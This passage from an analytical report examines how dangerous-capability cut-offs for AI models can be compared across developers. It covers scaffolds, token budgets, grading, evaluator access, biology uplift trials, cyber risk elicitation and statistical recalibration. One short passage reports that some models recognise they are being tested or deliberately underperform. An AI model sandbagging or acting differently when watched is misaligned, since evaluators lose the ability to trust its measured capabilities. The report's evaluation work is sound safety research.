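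Developers can tune a scaffold to their own models, which outside evaluators rarely have time to do. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, puts the resulting advantage at 2–4% for Claude and Gemini models. If developer A set its cut-off using its own scaffold and an outsider tests developer B's model with a generic one, the model's score will tend to be too low.

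Using one scaffold for every model removes that difference but may create another, because different models work best with different scaffolds. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran many combinations of models and scaffolds on the same 274 tasks. These are some of the mean scores.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Nanobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.5 | 67.1 | 64.2 |
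| GLM-5.3 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 65.2 |

With a cut-off of 68, Terra would need safeguards and Kimi-K3 would not if the evaluator used Claude Code, but the reverse would be true with OpenCode. Adding a fixed number of points would not convert scores from one scaffold to the other, because switching from Claude Code to OpenCode lowered Terra's score by 1.4 points and raised Kimi-K3's by 9.5.

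Which scaffold scores higher can depend on the model's developer. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on a test of general assistant tasks. On the harder questions, a scaffold with several cooperating agents beat a simple loop for Anthropic's three models but not for the Google and OpenAI models. Changing the scaffold shifted one Claude model's accuracy by as much as 28 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) also found that the ranking of three models depended on the scaffold, but it used only 15 tasks per combination, so a single task could shift a score by almost 7 points.

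Scaffolds do not always matter this much. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), each of three open-weight models attempted 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The scaffold may make no difference on questions that need no tools. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on a test of rare biological knowledge both with and without OpenAI's Codex scaffold, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

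For a safety decision, the best score each family can reach matters more than its score on a common scaffold, because an attacker can choose the tools. An evaluator could try several scaffolds per family on one set of tasks, then measure the best one on a different set, since reusing the same tasks would inflate the score of a scaffold that won partly by luck. The cut-off would also have to be recalculated from scores measured this way, or B's models would look more dangerous than they are.

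### Token budgets and repeated attempts

An agent that runs out of tokens or time fails even if it was close to a solution. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that larger token budgets substantially raised scores in cybersecurity, mathematics and other fields. Testing B with a smaller budget than A can therefore also make B seem less dangerous than it is.

Testing models with the same token budget can also mislead, because newer models make better use of large budgets. Suppose developer A set its threshold using tests limited to one million tokens, at which point its models had almost stopped improving. If developer B's newer model would keep improving up to ten million tokens, testing it at A's limit will make it look safer than it is.

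How much a larger budget raises scores depends on the model. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Token use also depends on the scaffold. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 1.3 million with another. Under a tight token limit, that difference would probably have led to different scores.

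Developers should therefore report a curve of success against budget instead of a single score. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a way to draw one. The evaluator runs the model once with a large budget, records when it solves each task, and then counts only the solutions that came before a given limit. Lowering the limit step by step gives the whole curve without any new runs. The method assumes that the model would have worked in the same way under the lower limit, which may not hold if the model can track its remaining budget. A developer borrowing a cut-off can then read its own model's score at the budget that A used and at the budget a serious attacker could have.

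Repeated attempts raise scores too. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a task in 20% of single attempts will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time. If developer A set its threshold by giving its models five attempts and counting any success, while developer B allows only one attempt, B's scores will be far too low to compare with A's threshold.

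Average scores are not enough to correct this. Take two invented models that both score 50% on a single attempt. One solves half the tasks every time and never solves the others, so it still scores 50% after five attempts. The other has an even chance on every task and rises to 97%. To tell them apart, the evaluator needs n attempts at each task and the number of successes, c. The chance that k attempts drawn at random from those n include a success is then

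1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Averaging this over the tasks gives a score for any k up to n.

The right number of attempts to give a model depends on the threat. A hacker can often see at once whether an exploit works and try again, so a score from many attempts is realistic. A novice in a laboratory may spend weeks finding out that an instruction was wrong, and may never learn which one, so a score from few attempts is more realistic.

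### Fine-tuning and grading

Some evaluators fine-tune a model before they test it, to bring out abilities that prompting does not reach. If one developer did this when it set its threshold, and another applies that threshold without fine-tuning its own model, the second developer's score will be too low. The fine-tuned score matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it.

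Both developers could standardise this step by using the same training examples and the same amount of compute, and by reporting scores from before and after training. The examples should not overlap with the test. The training could also teach the model a skill it did not have, which would make B's score too high. Developers can check for this by giving a much weaker model the same training. If it improves just as much, the training is probably teaching the skill rather than revealing it.

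Grading errors can be larger than any of these effects. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a case involving SecEval, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test that limits each answer to five tokens. One team reached GPT-5.4 through a service that rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions produced an error message. The grading program searched these messages for the letters A to D and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. A model family whose provider accepted the five-token limit would not have had this problem.

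Differences in grading also affect scores. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently. It scores 90% on average if the grader gives credit for each statement, but only 59% if all five must be right. A cut-off borrowed from A is therefore unsafe if B is graded more strictly, because B will score lower for the same ability, and too cautious if B is graded more leniently.

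Grading is the easiest condition to correct after testing, as long as both developers keep the full outputs. One grader can then regrade both sets, and experts can check a sample. If the grader is itself a model, it should come from neither developer. Weidener and colleagues applied this rule to the models that classified refusals in their study.

Some models also recognise that they are being tested, or deliberately underperform. Mowshowitz (2026), citing OpenAI's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that signs of this recognition increased from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Since these signs increased even within one family, evaluators cannot assume that two families recognise tests or underperform equally often.

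### What outside evaluators can check

Most of these corrections require more access than the public product provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What the evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
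| AL1 | Queries to the model before release, its visible reasoning, helpful-only variants, control over the classifiers, the system prompt and basic facts about training | Whether a low score comes from refusals or from lack of ability, and whether safeguards have obvious gaps |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples its answers, token probabilities, classifier responses and detailed descriptions of the developer's tests | Whether further training brings out more ability, and whether the developer's test conditions match the evaluator's |
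| AL3 | The model's internal activations and gradients, full internal test reports, the design of the developer's scaffold and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Whether the model is hiding ability, and whether the developer's reported results hold up |

AL1 would be enough to discover the refusal problem in GPT-6.2 Astra. Applying a cut-off that another developer had set on fine-tuned models would require AL2. Reproducing a score that depended on a private scaffold would require AL3, the only level that includes the scaffold's design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now without serious security risks. AL3 gives evaluators more opportunity to leak or reconstruct a company's secrets, although they could work through controlled interfaces or on the developer's premises.

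The first two access levels also give evaluators at least 20 business days, the figure in the EU's Code of Practice, and AL3 gives more. In practice, evaluators often get less time. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it first got access, and it had the updated variant for only the last week. It had one week for GPT-5.5. Evaluators with little time are likely to use an existing scaffold and skip fine-tuning, which tends to make scores too low.

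### Comparing biological evaluations across developers

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* in October 2026. The paper finds that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that developers have mostly evaluated the standard public deployment and paid less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes. Trusted-access customers may have fewer safeguards, so a score from the public version could be badly wrong for the version they use.

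*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the more detailed reports, OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a common reporting standard. Each report included some useful details that the others omitted, so a developer hoping to borrow a cut-off from one of them might be unable to repeat the test that produced it.

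GovAI recommends that developers report biological uplift in a standardised format. If a cut-off set for one model family is applied to another, the report would also have to state the model variant and its refusal rate, the scaffold, the budget, the number of attempts, any fine-tuning and the grading rules. A common format lets readers see which way the comparison is biased, although it does not make the tests alike.

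Having one outsider test every family would go further. The AI security firm Gray Swan does this for safeguards in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which runs private benchmarks on many developers' models. On its biological test, which covers 54 models, a single attack got past the safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. These figures measure resistance to misuse, not whether a model has reached a capability threshold. The same arrangement could work for capability if developers gave one tester their helpful-only variants and enough time to elicit each one's capabilities well.

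## Linking scores to harm when harm is rarely observed

Identical test conditions make two developers' scores comparable, but they don't show how much harm a given score implies. Hospitals can compare risk scores with patient outcomes. The Michigan team that tested Epic's sepsis predictor, for example, had 2,552 cases of sepsis to check it against. Developers can't check capability scores this way because nobody has a comparable list of catastrophes caused with the help of AI.

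Catastrophic outbreaks are too rare to calibrate capability scores against. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%. At that rate there would be one such outbreak about every 330 years, and AI would have contributed to only some of them.

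A clean record is weak evidence of low risk. Suppose ten model families each go a year without contributing to a catastrophe. If each has the same independent chance p of contributing to one that year, the probability that all ten have clean records is (1 − p)^10, which drops below 5% only when p is above about 26%. The record would rule out risks larger than that but provide almost no evidence against a risk of 1%.

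In place of real catastrophes, researchers use controlled trials with harmless tasks, experts' estimates, and records of lesser misuse.

### Two trials, similar models, different outcomes

Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest uplift trial in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half the participants, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the others also had AI models with the safety classifiers switched off.

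The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or raised it to about 17%.

The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split the work into 22 stages, and the AI group had a higher completion rate in 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4. If the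 model is right, there is a 95% chance that the true value is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

The trial was too small for the actual success rates. The team had planned for about 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing them.

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and coding tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This appears to be a ratio of odds, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The choice of ratio matters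 when comparing trials, since Active Site's cell culture result is 1.2 as a ratio of success rates and 1.8 as a ratio of odds.

Both teams offered models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly of the same generation, so the models' benchmark scores must have been similar. But the models' effect depended heavily on what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
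| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Cell culture in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The third row shows that a computer-based task doesn't guarantee a large gain. Everyone who attempted Long-Form Virology received the research paper containing the key method, so AI could help them less. Zhang and colleagues also left out part of the participants' instructions by mistake.

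An invented example shows how AI can be very good at answering questions and still barely change what people achieve. Suppose a laboratory task requires a piece of information and a manual skill. In one afternoon, 5% of novices find the information with the internet and 18% find it with AI. Given eight weeks, 90% find it with the internet and 98% with AI. If only 10% of novices have the manual skill, 9% complete the task in eight weeks without AI and 9.8% with it. AI more than triples the share who find the information in an afternoon, but the share who complete the task in eight weeks rises by only about 9% in relative terms.

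Some of Active Site's results fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn from video. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials for the cloning task sooner, but got them right no more often because the models often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

The baseline success rate also limits the ratio. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, so perfect assistance could have multiplied their success rate by at most 1.8.

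For these models, the same benchmark scores were associated with a fivefold gain on a virology test but no clear gain in the laboratory. A developer who borrows a threshold therefore has to know which outcome was used to set it.

### Neither trial separates the developers

Participants in both trials could switch freely between developers' models. The results therefore describe the effect of access to a mix of models, and don't link scores to uplift for Claude, Gemini or GPT models individually. Suppose people relied equally on three families, two of which had no effect while the third multiplied success by 2.2. The average multiplier would be 1.4, the same as Active Site's pooled estimate, and a cut-off based on it would be unsafe for the third family.

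Usage records can't fully solve this problem, because participants chose their own models. Someone who was struggling might have tried a second developer's model, which would make that model look unhelpful. The mix of models also changed during the Active Site trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended.

The mixture is a sensible choice for estimating total risk. Zhang and colleagues allowed it because an attacker can use several models too. But a developer applies a cut-off to one model at a time.

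No later published trial appears to fill the gap. Anthropic's trials of its own models come closest. On a paper-based virus reconstruction task, PhD-level participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as participants with only the internet. In a later trial, experts planning a catastrophic biological scenario averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it. These trials measure uplift from Claude, so another developer would have to repeat them with its own models before anyone could compare the two families. RAND's 2024 red-team study tested two models separately. Attack plans scored slightly lower with one model than with the internet alone and slightly higher with the other, but neither difference was statistically significant.

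A trial that compared families would need many more people. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p1 and p2, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)².

For the rates that Active Site planned for, this gives 72, close to the 75 the team calculated. Distinguishing a family whose users succeed 40% of the time from one whose users succeed 30% of the time would require about 385 people in each group, or more if the evaluator didn't know beforehand which family was likely to be more helpful. That study would compare the families at only one score each, and fully linking scores to uplift requires several.

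### How experts turned Cybench scores into probabilities

Where there is no trial, experts can estimate the outcome from a score. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, tried this with Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, went through these steps:

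1. They wrote a scenario in which a cybercrime group tricks its way into a very large American company, installs malware, spreads through the network and steals data or money.
2. They picked one stage, developing and deploying the malware, and gave the experts a starting figure. Professional forecasters had estimated that such a group would succeed 25% of the time without AI.
3. They chose five Cybench puzzles and ordered them by how long the fastest human team had taken, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.
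4. For each puzzle, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to succeed if this was the hardest puzzle its AI could solve.
5. The experts spent seven and a half minutes reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in their group, and two and a half minutes revising it.
6. The researchers averaged the final estimates and fitted a curve through them.

The curve converts a Cybench result into a probability. It gave 30–35% for the best models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and 40–65% for a model that could solve the whole benchmark.

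Much of that width comes from a disagreement between the two groups of experts. These are their final estimates for the first four puzzles.

| Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |

Group A thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI that solved hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B replied, in effect, that real malware development is messier and less self-contained than a puzzle. If a regulator required stronger safeguards whenever the chance of success reached 50%, only Group A would demand them for a model that could solve the fourth puzzle.

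The estimates for that puzzle come from only five people, and discussion had brought the estimates within each group closer together, so the five estimates amount to something like two independent opinions. Some experts also felt pushed to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, since the experts disagree about what solving them means. They recommend tests closer to the real task, including uplift trials.

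### From one stage to a yearly loss

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the pilot to whole attacks. The method set out by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has six steps. The modeller chooses scenarios, breaks each into measurable parts, estimates the risk without AI, picks benchmarks, asks experts how each part changes with the benchmark result, and combines the answers. For a cyberattack, the parts fit together as

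expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success.

The chance of success is itself a product. With s_1 to s_n for success at each stage of the attack and B for the benchmark result,

P(success | B) = P(s_1 | B) × P(s_2 | s_1, B) × … × P(s_n | s_(n−1), B).

For each part and each level of B, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A computer then draws random values from each expert's ranges thousands of times and calculates the yearly harm for each draw. This produces a range of losses in dollars instead of a single probability. A regulator could compare that range with a limit on expected damage, which isn't possible with any of the capability thresholds described so far.

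*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It used Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws. The best AI of the time raised the estimated risk for seven of the nine kinds of attack.

Nine human experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of the scenario's ten parts at each of five benchmark levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented experts, estimated the other eight scenarios. It also estimated the ransomware scenario, where its probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk that the humans expected could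 be more than ten times as large as Claude's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

Multiplying many parts also magnifies differences between model families. For example, if a risk estimate multiplies eight parts and each is 10% higher for family B than for the model the experts imagined, B's true risk is 1.1^8, or about 2.1, times the estimate, even though no single expert judgement would look badly wrong.

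### Which model the experts had in mind

SaferAI asks experts about "a theoretical LLM" that almost always solves the puzzle in question and everything easier, and usually fails at anything harder. In its instructions, it encourages them to work out what else such a model could do. The question mentions no developer, so the estimates nominally describe a generic model.

Experts have to base that picture on models they know. For example, one member of Group A reasoned that the models on the market in early 2025 could already solve the first puzzle, so if this made a substantial difference, it might have shown up in real attacks by then.

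The ransomware experts raised the problem more directly. Some of them had to judge from a coding benchmark whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom. One argument was that skills rose together in older models, so a model that was good at coding was also good at negotiating. Reinforcement learning has weakened that connection, and a newer model may be excellent at technical work without writing any better. Given the same benchmark score, an expert who pictured an older model would expect more help with negotiation than one who pictured a newer model.

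Models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. To place o3 on the scale, the researchers added those ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of ranks starting from 1 that adds up to no more than that. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. A model that solved exactly those 14 would get the same position and the same estimated risk. But o3 can find a few difficult flaws and the other model many simple ones, a difference that could matter a great deal to an attacker.

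Elicited estimates are therefore best read as an average over the models that experts know, in unknown proportions. An organiser could measure how much this matters by choosing two model families with the same overall score and giving half the experts one family's task-by-task results and half the other's. If the two halves gave different estimates, the benchmark score alone would not be enough to estimate harm. The eight scenarios that Claude estimated could be checked in a similar way, by putting the same questions to another developer's model.

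### What records of misuse can add

Real attacks would be the best check on these estimates, and there are more of them in cybercrime than in biology. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 cyber incidents involving AI. Researchers can at least use such records to spot a badly wrong forecast, such as a risk model that predicts ten times the usual damage when yearly losses hardly change.

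Reports of attacks are hard to use for calibrating a cut-off for one model family. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so nobody knows how many attempts were made for each success. The reports also tend to describe models that developers have since replaced.

Reported misuse is also hard to compare across developers, because they may detect different shares of it. Suppose criminals misuse developer A's models 20 times and A detects half the cases, while they misuse developer B's models 100 times and B detects 5%. A reports ten cases and B reports five, so B's models look half as dangerous even though criminals misused them five times as often. Developers of open-weight models may detect almost no misuse, because people can run those models on their own computers.

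SaferAI's researchers ran one small check on the baseline figures, which estimate risk without AI. They secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was due to review, and he objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer can catch errors in a baseline, but the check involved only one reviewer and didn't cover estimates of uplift.

### How well forecasters predicted the laboratory trial

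The Active Site trial offers a rare test of experts' judgement about uplift itself. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked their respondents, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks. The table gives median predictions.

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
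| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Respondents overall expected AI to more than double the completion rate. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, had the least accurate median forecast, but there were only 17 of them and the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated how quickly scores would rise while overestimating how much a model with a given score would help a novice. A cut-off based on that overestimate would be too low and would trigger safeguards too early. One trial in biology can't show whether experts make the same mistake about cyberattacks.

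### Are proxy outcomes informative?

Completing a harmless laboratory task is a proxy for building a weapon. One reason to use it is that both require some of the same skills. If novices with AI can't keep cells alive or assemble DNA, they are unlikely to manage a more complicated project alone. Survey respondents also expected success at the trial's tasks to correlate closely with the ability to construct an influenza virus.

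The trial also changed some respondents' estimates of the risk of a huge outbreak. Of the 65 who took a second survey after the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. Respondents therefore associated a fivefold gain on the proxy with roughly double the risk they had estimated before the results.

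But these answers show that experts believe the proxy is informative, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of proxy results with real attacks. Nobody has made that comparison because real attacks are rarely observed, which is also why nobody can calibrate benchmark scores against them.

The proxy also leaves out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and it set the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. An attacker working alone would have to obtain everything and avoid being caught, so success in the trial overstates the chance of success outside it.

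Other features of the trial could make it underestimate AI's real-world effect. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. A determined attacker might learn to use the models better, work for longer than eight weeks or have specialised tools. In a post for METR, one of the researchers behind the trial concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

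For model families, the proxy adds another link that can differ. Write Z for the proxy result and H for actual harm. If the score adds nothing once Z and the family are known, then

P(H | S, F) = Σ P(H | Z = z, F) × P(Z = z | S, F),

where the sum runs over all proxy results z. An uplift trial with one family's models estimates the second factor on the right. The first has to come from judgement, and using one value for every family assumes that equal proxy results mean equal danger. That could fail if one family was good at explaining laboratory techniques and another was better at planning and at obtaining materials. Their users might do equally well in a trial that supplied the materials, and very differently outside it.

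Proxies are more reliable when a developer uses them to rule danger out. If people with strong AI, a good interface and plenty of time still struggle with an easier version of the task, they probably can't do the real one. Success on the easier version is much weaker evidence of how likely an attack is. Developers could also use benchmarks to rule danger out when models did worse than experts on them, but according to the METR post, models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks.

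The post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, though later ones should be quicker to set up. Adding another model to the mixture available to participants would be cheap, because most of the costs are fixed, but to support a cut-off for a particular family, the organisers would have to give some participants only that family's models.

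## Correcting a cut-off with data from the new family

Suppose a developer runs an uplift trial in which participants use only its own model, and more of them succeed than a borrowed cut-off implies. The developer could discard the cut-off and start again, but it would lose the original data on how quickly risk rises with the score, which a single trial can't provide. Medical statisticians in this position usually keep the existing predictor and change only as much of it as the new data can support, which they call updating. Debray and colleagues repeat the standard advice to first measure how the unchanged predictor performs on the new cases, which is necessary to tell whether the update helped.

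### Five degrees of updating

A typical clinical predictor multiplies each of a patient's characteristics by a coefficient and adds up the results. The total is the linear predictor,

LP = a + b_1 × x_1 + … + b_k × x_k,

and it equals the log odds of the outcome. Statisticians can adapt it to a new population in five ways, which need more and more data.

| Method | Equation in the new population | Numbers to estimate |
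|---|---|---|
| No change | logit(p) = LP | 0 |
| Recalibration-in-the-large | logit(p) = d + LP | 1 |
| Logistic recalibration | logit(p) = d + m × LP | 2 |
| Model revision | a and every b estimated afresh | k + 1 |
| Model extension | the same, with new predictors added | more than k + 1 |

Recalibration-in-the-large changes only the intercept, by a correction, d, called the calibration-in-the-large. A statistician finds d by fitting a logistic regression with LP as an offset (a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1). Logistic recalibration also multiplies all the old coefficients by the calibration slope, m, so their relative sizes stay the same. Revision lets those relative sizes change. Extension adds information that the old predictor lacked, such as a new blood test.

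If an AI risk predictor uses a single benchmark score, it has only one coefficient, so logistic recalibration and revision are the same. They differ if the predictor combines several scores, such as one for virology knowledge and one for agentic work. Revision could then give agentic work more weight in one family than in another.

More thorough updates are not always better. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, updated a predictor of whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. Its developers used 409 hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men from a Dutch screening study. The intercept was too low by 2.58 for the screened men, so their true odds of indolent cancer were about 13 times the predicted odds. A man with a predicted chance of 10% had a true chance of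 about 59%.

The slope was almost perfect, at 1.01, so the predictor needed only a new intercept. When Vergouwe and colleagues instead re-estimated all the coefficients, they overfitted the predictor. They estimated that the refitted version would have a slope of 0.86 in further patients from the same population, or 0.76 if it were refitted using only the first 100 men.

Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, tried the methods on groups of heart attack patients ranging in size from 200 (14 deaths) to 10,000 (700 deaths). They too preferred the simpler updates. They advised researchers to attempt revision only with fairly large samples, and to combine it with shrinkage.

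### Shrinkage

Shrinkage pulls a re-estimated coefficient part of the way back to its recalibrated value:

coefficient used = recalibrated + w × (re-estimated − recalibrated).

The weight w ranges from 0 (logistic recalibration) to 1 (full revision). If the recalibrated coefficient is 0.10, the re-estimated one is 0.30 and w is 0.4, the statistician uses 0.18. The weight should be small when the sample is small, because more of the apparent change is likely to be noise.

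Another way to shrink is to penalise the fit for every departure from the recalibrated coefficients. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017) did this for a predictor used when a woman has a positive pregnancy test but an ultrasound scan cannot find the pregnancy. The original data came from 197 women, only 12 of whom had an ectopic pregnancy, so the predictor was probably overfitted. At a second hospital its two calibration slopes were 0.63 and 0.44. Logistic recalibration brought both close to 1. Revising the coefficients without a penalty made the slopes slightly worse again, and adding the penalty corrected this.

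The same study tried extension by adding the hormone progesterone to the predictor. At the second hospital, an index of how well the predictor distinguished the three possible outcomes rose only from 0.80 to 0.81. For revision, Van Calster and colleagues suggest having at least 10, and preferably 20, cases in the rarest outcome category for each coefficient. An uplift trial with 20 successes could therefore support at most one or two coefficients.

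### Choosing a method by closed testing

A researcher who tries every method and keeps the one that fits best will nearly always choose revision, because more adjustable numbers always fit the same data at least as well. Vergouwe and colleagues propose a closed testing procedure to prevent this. It compares full revision with each simpler method in turn:

1. Compare revision with the original predictor. If revision does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
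2. Otherwise, compare revision with a new intercept alone. If revision does not fit significantly better, adopt the new intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare revision with logistic recalibration. If revision does not fit significantly better, adopt logistic recalibration. If it does, adopt revision.

Each comparison is a likelihood ratio test, whose statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two versions. The researcher compares this statistic with a chi-squared distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of extra estimates, which is k + 1, k and k − 1 in the three steps. The original predictor is changed only if it fails the first test, so the chance of altering a sound predictor stays close to the chosen significance level. In simulations with a 5% level, that chance was between 5% and 8%.

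For the prostate predictor, which has seven coefficients, the first statistic was 326 on 8 degrees of freedom, so the original predictor clearly needed some change. The second was 7.3 on 7 degrees of freedom (p = 0.40), so the procedure stopped after updating the intercept.

A predictor of death after brain injury needed a different correction. In the original trials 24% of patients had died, against 34% in a later European survey. The intercept was still off by only 0.01, because the survey's patients were in worse condition and the predictor already accounted for that. However, the slope was 1.25, and the procedure led to revision. Similarly, if users of an AI family succeed more often simply because its models have higher scores, that does not show that the family is more dangerous than its scores suggest.

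A statistically significant result can also lead to an update that hardly matters. With data on 2,019 children from a study of fever and serious infection, the procedure led to re-estimating all 12 coefficients, but the c-statistic rose only from 0.76 to 0.77.

### How a new intercept moves the cut-off

A cut-off for an AI model is usually a score, so the correction has to be converted from log odds into points. Suppose that risk depends on the score s through

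logit(p) = a + b × s,

and that the highest acceptable risk is p*. Setting p equal to p* and solving for s gives the cut-off:

cut-off = (logit(p*) − a) / b.

If the new family's intercept is a + d, the cut-off becomes

(logit(p*) − a − d) / b = old cut-off − d / b.

The cut-off falls by d / b, whatever level of risk is acceptable. When risk rises slowly with the score, b is small, so even a modest d moves the cut-off a long way. If the slope also changes, by a factor m, the cut-off is ((logit(p*) − d) / m − a) / b.

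The figures in this example are invented. A developer has found that a = −7 and b = 0.08, where p is the chance that a novice using the model completes a harmless proxy task. The developer accepts a risk of 20%. Since logit(0.20) = −1.39, the cut-off is (−1.39 + 7) / 0.08 = 70.2.

A second developer has a model that scores exactly 70.2, and 60 people use it in a trial. The borrowed equation predicts 12 successes, but 20 people succeed. The predicted odds of success were 12 to 48, or 1 to 4, and the observed odds are 20 to 40, or 1 to 2. The odds have doubled, so d = ln 2 = 0.69. Its standard error is

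√(1/20 + 1/40) = 0.27,

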